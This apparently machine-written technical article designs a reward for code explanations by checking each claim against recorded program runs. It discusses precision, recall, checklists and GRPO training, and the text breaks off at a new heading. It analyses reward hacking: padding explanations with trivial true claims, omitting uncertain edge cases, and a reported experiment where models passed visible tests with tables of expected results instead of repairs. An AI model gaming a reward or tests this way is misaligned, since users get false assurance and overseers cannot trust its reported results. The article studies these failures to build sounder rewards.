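# Turning claim-by-claim trace checks into a reward for code explanations

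## Code explanations, recorded runs and claim verdicts

A code explanation describes in ordinary language what a piece of code does. It may be a one-line comment above a function, a page of documentation, or a programming assistant's answer when someone pastes in unfamiliar code. People read explanations so that they can use, review or repair a program without working through every line. Large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it, now write many of these explanations.

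A false code explanation does harm because readers act on it. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) give the example of a comment that wrongly describes a method as throwing an exception when the input is zero. A programmer who trusts the comment writes code to catch the exception, and that code never runs. They had language models write 540 comments for Java methods and checked them by hand. About half of StarCoder's comments contained something false about the code's behaviour or purpose, as did a third of GPT-3's and a fifth of GPT-4's. All three models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

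One remedy is reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program gives each text the model writes a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. Code offers unusually good evidence for such a score, because anyone can run the program and record what it did. Splitting an explanation into separate claims and checking each one against the recording produces a list of verdicts. Training needs a single number, and there are many ways to reduce the list to one. No published study appears to have trained a model to write free-form code explanations using verdicts of this kind, so the evidence on how to combine them comes from related work on training models to write long factual answers, scoring code summaries, and teaching models to predict a program's execution.

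Existing practice instead rewards similarity to a reference description. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than fifty papers on reinforcement learning for software. Where the task was to describe code in words, the reward came from BLEU or ROUGE, which count the word sequences a text shares with the reference. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that these formulas track overlap better than meaning, but still recommend similarity as the main reward for this task because the field defines success as agreement with the reference. The results of Kang and colleagues count against that recommendation. On 141 comments with clear labels, BLEU scores showed no statistically significant relation to whether a comment was accurate. A single error, such as writing "0" instead of "None" in an otherwise perfect sentence, hardly changes the overlap.

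### A function and two recorded runs

A small Python function is enough to show each step.

```python
def capped_mean(values, limit):
    total, count = 0, 0
    for value in values:
        if value < 0:
            continue
        if count == limit:
            break
        total += value
        count += 1
    if count == 0:
        return None
    return total / count
```

The function loops through the list and skips negative values. At each remaining value, it stops if it has already counted `limit` values, and otherwise adds the value to the total. It then returns the mean of the values it counted, or `None` if it counted nothing.

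A trace is a recording of one run of a program: the lines executed, the values of the variables, any exceptions and the return value. *ExecVerify* (2026), which describes a system that already takes rewards from traces, writes a trace as a sequence of pairs $(l_t, \sigma_t)$, where $l_t$ is the statement executed at step $t$ and $\sigma_t$ holds the values and types of the variables at that moment. Thakur, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Think Like You Execute*, collect theirs with PySnooper, a Python tool that logs each function entry, executed line, change of a variable and return value. Trimmed to the essentials, two runs of the function look like this:

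```
Run A   call        values=[4, -2, 6, 8], limit=2
        value=4     total=4, count=1
        value=-2    continue
        value=6     total=10, count=2
        value=8     break
        return      5.0

Run B   call        values=[-1, -3], limit=5
        value=-1    continue
        value=-3    continue
        return      None
```

Scoring needs a recording of a real run. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) defines a trace in nearly the same words, but has a model assemble it from the explanation and the source code, so the trace can repeat the explanation's mistakes.

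### Splitting an explanation into claims

A claim is one statement in an explanation that can be true or false on its own. *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting invented content in text, requires that a checker can verify the claim against the source and that the claim cannot be split into smaller factual units with truth values of their own. *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026), a method for scoring code summaries, splits them only into sentences, which takes less work and is more predictable. But if only half of a sentence like "Skips negative values and returns 0 if it has counted nothing" is true, a single verdict has to mark the true half as wrong or the false half as right.

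Splitting text too finely can also produce false claims. In a worked example in *CLATTER*'s instructions, a description of a blue motorcycle parked by paint-chipped doors is split into five "facts", one of which is that the doors are paint. With code, the part usually lost is the condition. "Returns `None` when it has counted nothing" is true of `capped_mean`, but Run A contradicts the shortened claim "returns `None`". *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) forbids splits that damage the meaning or separate a clause from its subject, and it also requires that a claim make sense out of context. "It then stops" doesn't meet that last requirement until someone adds what stops and when.

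Filling in a claim's missing context means rewriting it, and a rewrite can silently correct an error that should be preserved. For this reason, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) separates claim extraction from checking and has the extracting model copy claims verbatim. Suppose an explanation claims that a function "returns 0" when it actually returns `None`. If the extracting model has access to the code and writes `None` instead, the false explanation receives the reward of a true one during training. But the requirement that claims be verbatim conflicts with the requirement that they be self-contained, so a scorer has to allow some rewriting while hiding from the rewriting model any information that would let it make corrections. Kang and colleagues take a similar precaution by giving the model that turns comments into tests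 only the method's name and arguments, not its body.

### From a claim to a verdict

A claim in ordinary words can't be checked directly against a trace. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) illustrates this with a program that merges intervals and the remark that the intervals should be sorted before merging. Suppose the program sorts them by end point when it should sort by start point. No automatic check can catch this mistake from the remark alone. A person or a model must first turn the remark into a condition on the program's variables, which requires deciding what "sorted" means.

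Kang and colleagues have a language model restate each comment as a set of properties of the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]", and then write three tests for each property. Claims in this form can also be checked against a trace. The checker finds every point in the recorded runs where the condition holds and checks whether the behaviour follows. For the claim that `capped_mean` stops once it has counted `limit` values, the condition is that the loop has reached a non-negative value while `count` equals `limit`, and the behaviour is that the loop ends without adding that value. Run A meets the condition once, at the value 8, and the loop ends there, while run B never meets it.

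A claim can be supported, refuted or unsettled. It is supported if at least one recorded run exercises it and none contradicts it, so Run A is enough to support the claim about the limit. Support is weaker than proof, because no finite set of runs can establish a claim about every possible list. A claim is refuted if a recorded run contradicts it. Run B refutes "Returns 0 when it has counted nothing" because it returned `None`. In a real case from Kang and colleagues, a generated comment described a null return value for an unknown column key, but the test that supplied such a key ended in an exception. A claim is unsettled if the recorded runs neither exercise nor contradict it. "Raises `TypeError` if the first element is a string" is unsettled because neither list contains a string, even though anyone who knows Python can tell from the comparison with 0 that the claim is true.

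*CLATTER* uses three labels, supported, contradicted and neutral, which closely match these verdicts. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four for answers drawn from retrieved documents: supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. The "irrelevant" label makes relevance part of the verdict. A trace contains no information about relevance, so a scorer that relies on traces needs another source for it.

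The verdict can depend on how strictly the checker writes the condition. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for finding mismatches between code and documentation, discusses a function from a widely used Java library that tests whether a string begins with any of several prefixes. The documentation said the function ignored case, but it was case-sensitive. Runs in which the string and prefix have the same case don't test that claim, but a loosely written condition would count them as tests and mark the claim as supported. Looser matching carries a similar risk. Thakur and colleagues search a stretch of the trace for the variable names, values and control-flow words in each sentence, a procedure that rejected about 30 percent of their samples. It could accept the false claim "returns 0 when it has counted nothing" because 0 occurs in a full trace of Run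 B, as the value of `count`. They also compare the stated output with the known one, which would catch this error, but their texts each describe a single run, and an explanation of the whole function has no single output to compare.

Verdicts can also wrongly reject a correct description. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, one set of tests failed because a file was missing from the test environment, and another failed because the model had invented a property that the comment never mentioned. Kiecker and colleagues' tool guards against bad tests by having a model write a fresh implementation from the documentation alone. A failed test counts against the original code only if the fresh version passes it, and the tool drops the whole case if the fresh version fails any test that the original passed. On 71 mismatched and 71 matched pairs of code and documentation, 88 percent of the tool's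 alarms were correct, but it found only 21 percent of the mismatches. With nine matched pairs for every mismatched one, a ratio closer to that of real projects, the share of correct alarms fell to 39 percent. Checking claims against recorded runs may have different error rates, but a reward based on the verdicts will still include some false alarms and some missed errors.

Research on language models uses the word "faithful" in two senses, and a trace can test only the first. For Bae and colleagues, a faithful summary is true to the code. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) applies the word to written reasoning that shows how a model really arrived at its output. In one experiment there, models repaired buggy code and earned reward only for passing the visible tests. They learned to pass nearly all of those but only about a third of the hidden ones, because many answers were tables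 of expected results instead of repairs. The researchers measured how often the written reasoning mentioned this shortcut. An explanation can easily be faithful in one sense and not the other. A model that has seen a hundred functions like `capped_mean` may describe it perfectly but falsely claim to have stepped through the loop. For scoring code explanations, "faithful" means true to the program.

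### How a reward trains the model

The model in training, seen as a source of explanations with certain probabilities, is the policy. A common way to train it on a reward is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each program the policy writes a group of $G$ explanations, the scorer gives each a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares that reward with those of the rest of the group:

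$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the explanation's advantage. Four explanations with rewards 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the update makes the best one more probable and the worst one less probable, with a cap on the size of each step. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the policy then learns nothing from the group, however many of the explanations were wrong. The objective usually also includes a KL penalty, which is a weight $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen starting model.

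Evidence for the penalty is mixed. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) reports an average benchmark score of 60.24 with it and 61.11 without, a negligible difference. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) omits it for bug fixing but keeps a small one for story writing, where Llama models did not train stably without it. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty got worse over training when reward was rare. The penalty there, however, was computed against the recent version of the policy that wrote the samples, because the models had no pretrained starting point. Explanations are free prose, which makes them more like stories than bug fixes and is some reason to keep the penalty.

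### Three explanations of one function

Suppose someone who knows `capped_mean` has fixed in advance a behaviour checklist of what a good explanation should mention. Its four entries are that the function skips negatives, stops at the limit, returns the mean, and returns `None` when it has counted nothing. The policy writes three explanations.

SHORT makes one claim, that the function skips negatives. Both runs support it.

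FULL contains six claims. The first three are correct: the function skips negatives, stops once it has counted `limit` values, and returns their mean. Run B refutes the fourth, that the function returns 0 when it has counted nothing. The runs don't settle the last two, that a string as first element raises `TypeError` and that the author wrote the function for sensor readings.

PADDED repeats SHORT's claim and adds nine trivial ones: the function takes two arguments, the first is a list, the second is a whole number, `total` starts at 0, `count` starts at 0, the loop begins with the first element, `count` rises one step at a time, `count` never falls, and the function returns exactly once. The traces support all ten claims.

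| Measure | SHORT | FULL | PADDED | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 1 | 3 | 10 | PADDED, FULL, SHORT |
| Refuted claims | 0 | 1 | 0 | SHORT and PADDED level, then FULL |
| Unsettled claims | 0 | 2 | 0 | depends on whether they cost anything |
| Supported share of all claims | 1/1 | 3/6 | 10/10 | SHORT and PADDED level, then FULL |
| Checklist behaviours stated correctly | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | FULL, then SHORT and PADDED level |

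The verdicts alone don't determine how the three explanations rank. The order of SHORT and FULL depends on the penalty for a false claim. If unsettled claims don't count and each refuted claim cancels one supported claim, FULL wins 2 to 1. If each refuted claim cancels two, they draw, and with any larger penalty SHORT wins. The order of SHORT and PADDED depends on whether nine true statements that no reader needs earn nine points or none. No sensible rule based only on verdict counts will put FULL ahead of PADDED, because PADDED has more supported claims and none refuted or unsettled. Only the last row of the table puts FULL ahead, and that row depends on the checklist, which a person had to write.

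## Precision: the share of claims that are true

If a checker supports $s$ of the $n$ claims in an explanation, the explanation's precision is $P = s/n$. SHORT and PADDED both have a precision of 1. FULL has a precision of 3/6 if $n$ includes its two unsettled claims, or 3/4 if it doesn't.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made the measure common for long texts with *FActScore*. They asked language models for biographies of 183 people, split the answers into short statements with one piece of information each, and paid annotators to check every statement against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent, and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5 percent.

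FActScore's denominator contains every statement in the text, including those the annotators marked as irrelevant, so an irrelevant statement lowers the score as much as a false one. In the published figures for ChatGPT, supported statements made up 50.0 percent, unsupported ones 27.5, irrelevant ones 8.3, and refusals to answer the remaining 14.2. Leaving out the refusals gives a total of 85.8 percent, and 50.0 divided by 85.8 gives the score of 58.3 percent. An evaluation can leave out refusals, but a training run needs a reward for every text the model writes, and the precision of a text with no claims is 0/0, which is undefined. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, give such a text a truthfulness reward of 0, so that the model can't earn this reward with an empty answer.

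Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that most kinds of writing contain material nobody can check, such as advice, opinions and comparisons. Their measure, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. If a search finds no evidence for or against a verifiable claim, VeriScore counts it as unsupported. When annotators checked 320 extracted claims against search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive, so missing evidence caused nearly all the loss of precision. For FULL, the claim about `TypeError` describes a definite behaviour, so VeriScore's rule would keep it and count it as unsupported.

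Both measures are still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) rebuilds FActScore with open models and keeps its formula. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which trains models to write long factual answers, uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure.

### How finely to split

FULL scores 3/4 when its unsettled claims are left out. If the splitter divides "skips negative values" into "leaves negative values out of the total" and "leaves negative values out of the count", Run A supports both, and the score rises to 4/5. If the splitter instead divides the false claim into "returns a number when it has counted nothing" and "the value it returns when it has counted nothing is 0", Run B refutes both, and the score falls to 3/5. The explanation is the same in each case. GRPO compares explanations of the same program with each other, so splitting some more finely than others adds reward differences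 that have nothing to do with their content.

Song and colleagues give an example from SAFE, an earlier method that checks claims by web search. SAFE split one sentence about a museum into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If only the last is false, the sentence still scores 3/4. Annotators preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements.

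Splitting too little also causes trouble. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) tested splitters by how well the final verdicts on sentences and whole answers agreed with human labels. They measured agreement with macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives supported and unsupported texts equal weight, however common each is. The splitters that produced a moderate number of claims scored highest. VeriScore's prompt averaged 8.3 claims per text and scored 69.8, and a splitter they trained themselves averaged 8.1 and scored 71.8. FActScore's prompt averaged 22.9 claims and scored 65.5. A splitter from Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, left most texts almost whole, averaging 1.7 claims, and scored 65.9. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of claim size, because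 that last splitter ran on different models and one set of very long answers accounts for much of FActScore's high average.

The best claim size depends on the checker. Lu and colleagues found that, with retrieved evidence, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was most confident about claims containing a single fact, while a smaller T5 model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims containing four. Confidence tended to rise with accuracy (a correlation of 0.88), but confidence alone is a poor training signal. When they trained a splitter to raise the checker's confidence, accuracy improved clearly on answers from PerplexityAI but hardly at all on those from ChatGPT. Splitting claims into less than one fact each produced partly empty claims, such as "String exists" about a poetry collection called *The String*.

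For trace checks, it is sensible to count one condition with one behaviour as a claim, which is the form Kang and colleagues use to restate comments. The count still won't be perfectly stable, but the splitter can apply the same rule to every explanation.

### Duplicates and trivial claims

Even with a consistent splitter, PADDED gets credit for nine statements no reader needs. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that such padding can raise a precision score substantially. They wrote a few sample biographies full of obvious facts and others full of repetition, and trained two models to imitate each style. Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, had a FActScore of 54.0 percent for ordinary biographies, 83.0 percent for obvious ones and 78.0 percent for repetitive ones. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2 percent with obvious facts.

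Their remedy, CORE, selects claims between the splitting and the checking. Each claim $c$ gets a weight for how surprising it is, given a list $H$ of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes":

$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H} \, -\log P(c \mid h)$$

A claim has a weight close to zero if one of these statements makes it nearly certain. CORE then chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim follows from another and nearly all occur in the text. It can keep only one of the four claims about Longwood House. With CORE, the score for Mistral's obvious biographies fell from 83.0 to 36.2 percent and for its repetitive ones from 78.0 to 21.9, while the score for ordinary ones fell only slightly, from 54.0 to 49.6. The side effect was larger on medical questions, where the score for ordinary answers fell from 83.4 to 71.3.

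For code, someone would have to write a new list $H$, with entries like "the function takes arguments" and "a counter starts at 0". Even without the list, the filter would remove some of PADDED's filler, since "`count` never falls" follows from "`count` rises one step at a time". Claims that are specific but useless are harder to catch. For example, "`capped_mean` takes exactly two arguments" is informative in CORE's sense because it doesn't follow from `capped_mean` being a function, but anyone can read it off the first line. The filter also relies on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Jiang and colleagues tested these models on prose about people, places, entertainment and medicine, not on statements about loops and variables.

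Filtering matters most for explanations that contain errors. PADDED has no false claims, so its precision is 1 with or without filtering. But if FULL added PADDED's nine trivial claims, its score without the unsettled claims would rise from 3/4 to 12/13, and its one serious error would barely lower the reward. Jiang and colleagues tested this kind of padding on biographies by falsifying about half of the supported facts and then appending trivial sentences. With enough of these sentences, the falsified biographies had higher FActScores than the clean originals, but this never happened with CORE.

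### When another claim raises the score

A short calculation gives the incentive behind both padding and brevity. Take an explanation with $n$ claims, of which $s$ are supported, and add one that has probability $q$ of being true. Assume for now that the checker makes no mistakes and can settle every claim. The expected change in precision is

$$\frac{s+q}{n+1} - \frac{s}{n} = \frac{q-P}{n+1}$$

Adding a claim that has probability $q$ of being true raises expected precision only if $q$ is greater than the current precision $P$. FULL has a precision of 3/4, so any claim more than 75 percent likely to be true raises its expected score, however trivial the claim is. SHORT already has a precision of 1, so no added claim can raise its score. A second claim with a 95 percent chance of being true lowers SHORT's expected score to 0.975, and one that is certain to be true leaves it at 1.

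The expected precision of a set of claims is the average of their probabilities of being true, and an average can't exceed its largest member. A model can therefore always maximise expected precision by stating only the claim most likely to be true. This omits the less certain claims, which for code will often concern empty inputs, limits and exceptions. Those are also the behaviours a reader is least likely to work out at a glance.

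GRPO doesn't weaken this effect when reward differences are small, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Four explanations with rewards 1, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9 get the same advantages as four with rewards 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If nothing else in the group varies more, losing a few hundredths of reward for one extra claim can therefore push the policy as hard as losing much more would.

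Min and colleagues saw this problem in their own measure, FActScore. They give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They also found that, for every model they tested, statements near the end of a text were less accurate than those near the beginning, so a model could have raised its FActScore by stopping sooner. According to Li and colleagues, methods that train on precision alone often make models more conservative.

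### What mistaken verdicts do to the score

The reward depends on what the checker decides, which isn't always what is true. Let $\alpha$ be the share of true claims that the checker wrongly refutes and $\beta$ the share of false claims that it wrongly supports. An explanation whose true precision is $p$ then has an expected measured precision of

$$p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\beta = \beta + p(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

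The formula doesn't include the number of claims, so if the error rates are the same for every claim, a long explanation and a short one with the same true precision have the same expected score. Their scores vary by different amounts, though. The table assumes, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\beta$ is 0.2 and mistakes are independent.

| Explanation | True precision | Expected measured precision | Standard deviation | Chance of a perfect score |
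|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim, true | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 90% |
| Ten claims, all true | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 35% |
| Ten claims, nine true | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 8% |

The one-claim explanation usually scores 1 and occasionally 0, while the flawless ten-claim explanation usually loses credit for one or two claims. Their average scores are equal, but the short one scores higher 59 percent of the time and lower only 10 percent of the time. In a GRPO group of two, the higher reward gets an advantage of 1 and the lower one gets −1, regardless of the size of the gap, so training would favour the short explanation. This effect fades in larger groups, where the standard deviation depends less on any one pair of scores.

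Checking mistakes also make differences in precision look smaller. In the table, a true gap of 0.10 between the two long explanations becomes a measured gap of 0.07, because the formula multiplies differences in $p$ by $1-\alpha-\beta$. That factor can come close to zero. On long chatbot answers, Magomere and colleagues found that checking with the splitter of Lu and colleagues correctly identified 93.7 percent of the supported answers but 8.0 percent of the unsupported ones. These rates are for whole answers, but if they held for single claims, the factor would be about 0.02. An explanation with no false claims would then score 0.94 on average, and one with half its claims false would score 0.93.

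A checker can be accurate on average and still give poor rewards. Min and colleagues compared automatic checkers on biographies written by ChatGPT, which human annotators had given a FActScore of 58.3. A small Llama model combined with a second method estimated 58.7, and ChatGPT as checker estimated 65.1. Yet ChatGPT was better at identifying individual unsupported statements, with an F1 score (a balance of missed errors and false alarms) of 80.2 against 70.5. Most of its mistakes were unsupported statements marked as supported, while the Llama checker's mistakes in each direction roughly cancelled out. This cancellation is useful for ranking whole models but helps little in training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes any constant overestimate. The accuracy of single verdicts matters more for training, so ChatGPT was the better choice.

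Uneven error rates do more lasting damage than noise. Suppose the checker wrongly refutes 5 percent of true claims about ordinary inputs but 20 percent of true claims about edge cases, because checking those takes a carefully written condition and a run that reaches it. An explanation with one true claim about ordinary inputs then has an expected score of 0.95, while one with six such claims and four true claims about edge cases has an expected score of 0.89. In the rule about adding claims, $q$ becomes the probability that the checker will support the claim, so even a model that understood the program perfectly would score better by leaving the edge cases out. More training data won't remove this bias. Whoever builds the scorer should measure error rates separately for each kind of claim, on explanations checked by hand, before using it as a reward.

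### Errors of unequal harm

FActScore gives every statement the same weight, an assumption Min and colleagues state. This assumption is often wrong for code explanations. If an explanation of `capped_mean` calls the variable `count` "counter", a reader with the code open will notice, and the mistake will do no harm. If it says that the function returns 0 when it has counted nothing, a programmer may check for 0 and miss the `None` that the function actually returns. Either mistake, alongside three true claims, gives a precision of 3/4.

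An importance weight $w_i$ for each claim can separate them:

$$P_w = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{supported}} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If each of the three true claims has a weight of 1, a wrong variable name with a weight of 0.5 gives a score of 0.86, and a wrong return value with a weight of 3 gives 0.50. Someone has to choose these weights by judgement, because a trace doesn't show how much a mistake would harm a reader. CORE weights claims by how surprising they are, which doesn't solve the problem, because a wrong variable name can be as surprising as a wrong return value. People could probably apply only a few broad classes consistently, with a heavy class for return values, exceptions and changes to outside data, and a light class for internal names.

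Even simple classes of claims create new ways to inflate the score. "The function returns exactly once" is a claim about returning, so a rule that weights claims by topic would give PADDED triple credit for one of its least informative statements. Applying the heavier weight only to false claims avoids this, because every true claim then counts as 1.

Neither version removes the incentive to say little, and both strengthen it for the claims that matter most. Adding a claim of weight $w$ to an explanation of total weight $W$ changes expected weighted precision by $w(q-P_w)/(W+w)$. The sign still depends only on whether $q$ exceeds the present score, but the size of the change grows with $w$. If an explanation has three true claims of weight 1, adding a fourth that is 90 percent likely to be true lowers the expected score by 0.025 at weight 1 and by 0.05 at weight 3. Applying the extra weight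 only to false claims gives the same loss of 0.05. A model that is fairly sure which exception a function raises therefore has more reason to leave it out when mistakes about exceptions carry a larger penalty, unless the reward also penalizes the omission.

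## Recall: charging for important behaviour left out

Recall is the weighted share of behaviours on a checklist that an explanation states correctly. Rewarding it gives a model a reason to mention behaviour it is unsure about, which precision discourages. If the checklist entries have total weight $W$, adding a claim about an uncovered entry of weight $w$ raises expected recall by $qw/W$, where $q$ is the probability that the claim is right. A wrong claim leaves recall unchanged, so recall alone doesn't discourage guessing, and a reward needs some form of precision as well.

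Language models often leave things out when they write about code. In *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025), models explained how passages of documentation relate to code. On average, missing key details accounted for 39.3 percent of the errors in these explanations, incomplete explanations for 30.0 percent, and straying into low-level detail for only 8.4 percent.

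Precision barely changes when an answer leaves out important information. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then rewrite each answer without the most important information. On questions with a single right answer, the share of vital facts present fell from 52 to 27 percent, while the average FActScore went from 82.6 to 82.8 percent. The rewriting was cruder than intended and removed about a quarter of all claims, but FActScore didn't reflect that loss either.

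A scorer can compute precision from the explanation and a checker alone. Recall also requires a list of what the explanation should have contained, and for many open questions nobody can settle that list. As Wanner and colleagues point out, nothing establishes whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their birthplace. A function is a much smaller subject, with a fixed number of lines and branches, and a trace shows which of them a run used and what the run output. Existing documentation is a poor substitute for a trace. In the benchmark *ReCUBE* (2026), 54.4 percent of the functions have no documentation and another 27.5 percent have one line. Only 10.9 percent have detailed documentation with sections for arguments, return values and exceptions.

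### From traces to a checklist

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) lists requirements for code explanations. Several concern things a trace can show, such as side effects, changes of state, the order of execution and edge cases. Others, such as the purpose of the code and analogies for beginners, need another source. The list of behaviour an explanation should cover can follow what a trace records, starting with what the caller gets back.

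The first step is to group the runs by the return statement that ended them. For `capped_mean`, Run A ended at `return total / count` with the value 5.0, and Run B ended at `return None`. Which statement a run reaches depends on whether `count` is 0. That gives two entries, but neither trace contains the word "mean", so a person or a model has to generalise from 5.0 using the source code, and may get it wrong. For example, "Returns the mean of the first two non-negative values" fits Run A, but a third run with the same list and a limit of 3 returns 6.0, which refutes it. Each draft entry therefore needs checking against runs that its writer didn't see.

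The next step is to check the trace for which outcomes of each `if` occurred and what followed. A negative value led to `continue` in both runs, and a count equal to the limit led to `break` in Run A. These become the entries about skipping negatives and stopping at the limit.

Exceptions have to be chosen more selectively. Neither run raised one, but a list starting with a string would raise a `TypeError`. Almost every Python function fails on some input of the wrong type, and including all such failures would make the other behaviour hard to find. A sensible rule is to include only exceptions that the code raises on purpose or that a plausible input triggers.

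To catch changes to state, the recorder also has to save the contents of the arguments and any shared objects before and after the call. In `capped_mean`, the variables `total` and `count` change, but they disappear when the function returns, so they need no entry. If the function sorted `values` in place, the caller's own list would come back in a different order, and that change would need an entry. Some functions also make calls with outside effects, such as writing a file, updating a database or sending a message, though `capped_mean` does not. A trace of executed lines shows that such a call happened, but the recorder must also log the call's arguments to show what it did.

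The result is a long list with many repeats. For example, Run A skips −2, and Run B skips −1 and −3, which are three observations of one behaviour. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) handles the same problem in facts from retrieved documents by grouping near-duplicates and keeping one fact from each group. Filtering for importance shortens the list further. Li and colleagues had an average of 38 verified facts per question for their 14-billion-parameter model, and used a language model to cut these to 11 by removing duplicates and inessential facts.

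Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter filter in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, where they train models to write programs with machine-checked proofs. In one task, the reward includes hidden tests of intermediate steps in the proof. They first run every test on the program as the model receives it and drop those that already pass, because the model can pass them without doing any work. On one benchmark this removed about two thirds of the candidates. The equivalent for explanations is to drop any checklist entry that a reader can get from the function's first line. That would remove "takes exactly two arguments", which is specific enough to pass CORE's filter. The stricter filter can also remove too much. Most of the proof tasks had no hidden tests left, and a very simple function might likewise end up with an empty checklist.

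For `capped_mean`, merging and filtering leave the same four entries that a person wrote earlier.

### Behaviour that no run reaches

A checklist built from traces can include only behaviour that occurred in a recorded run. If Run A were the only recording, the checklist would have no entry for `None`, so FULL would have perfect recall and nothing would contradict its false claim that the function returns 0.

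| Recorded runs | Checklist entries | SHORT | FULL | PADDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | negatives, limit, mean | 1/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| B only | negatives, `None` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and B | all four | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

With Run B alone, the three explanations tie, and a GRPO group made up of them would teach the policy nothing about coverage.

A coverage tool reveals this kind of gap by reporting which lines and branches a set of runs executed. After Run A, it would mark `return None` as never reached. Whoever builds the checklist can then look for an input that reaches that line, or leave the program out of training if they can't find one. Measuring coverage takes little work and should be required before using any trace-based checklist.

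However, full coverage doesn't make the list complete. Runs A and B together execute every line of `capped_mean` and both outcomes of every `if`, but they miss what happens when `limit` is negative. The count starts at 0 and only rises, so it never equals a negative limit, and the function averages every non-negative value in the list. Someone who passes −1 by mistake would want to know that.

Small, deliberate changes to the code, called mutations, can expose gaps like this one. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) mutate a program, ask a model to summarise both versions, and have people judge whether the two summaries reveal the change. On 150 mutated versions of 50 programs written by people, GPT-4's summaries revealed the change 49.3 percent of the time and GPT-5.2's 85.3 percent.

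The same trick can test a checklist. Changing `count == limit` to `count > limit` makes Run A return 6.0 instead of 5.0, so the entry about stopping at the limit correctly fails. Changing it to `count >= limit` alters nothing in either run, although the new program, unlike the original, stops immediately and returns `None` when the limit is negative. If no entry detects a mutation, either the two programs are equivalent or the runs and the checklist don't cover the difference. Here, a run with a limit of −1 shows that the programs differ. Someone still has to decide whether the checklist needs an entry for negative limits.

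### Three ways to choose the denominator

The simplest denominator is a fixed number. SAFE introduced a recall of this kind, and VeriScore adopted it. If $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ the number a good answer should have, then

$$\text{Recall@}K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

The cap is necessary because $S/K$ exceeds 1 when a text has more than $K$ supported claims. The formula needs no checklist, but it doesn't weight claims by importance. With $K = 4$, SHORT scores 1/4, FULL 3/4 and PADDED 1. Each of the first four supported claims adds 1/4, whether it states the return value or something trivial. Jafari and colleagues also object that SAFE sets $K$ to the median number of claims in answers from a collection of models, so the standard depends on the models under evaluation. For code, any single $K$ would be wrong for most functions, because a function that reads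 a stored value may have one behaviour worth mentioning, while a file parser may have thirty.

A second option is to sample the list from a model, as Li and colleagues do to build the checklists for their training method, KLCF. The unaltered base model answers each question eight times, an extraction model pulls out the claims, and another model checks each one against Wikipedia. Only supported claims can enter the checklist. This makes the checklist a realistic target, because the model is able to say what is on it, but a fact missing from all eight answers can't appear. That limitation matters more for code. If all eight explanations of `capped_mean` leave out the `None` case, the checklist will too, even though a single run would reveal it.

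The third option is to draw the list from the subject itself. For a biography, that means retrieved documents, and Jafari and colleagues warn that missing or conflicting documents distort the measured recall. For a function, it means the source code and recorded runs. These have gaps too, but they don't contradict each other unless the program behaves randomly or depends on something outside it. Explanations sampled from models can suggest behaviours to test, but the list shouldn't be limited to what they mention.

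### What happens when a model trains on a checklist

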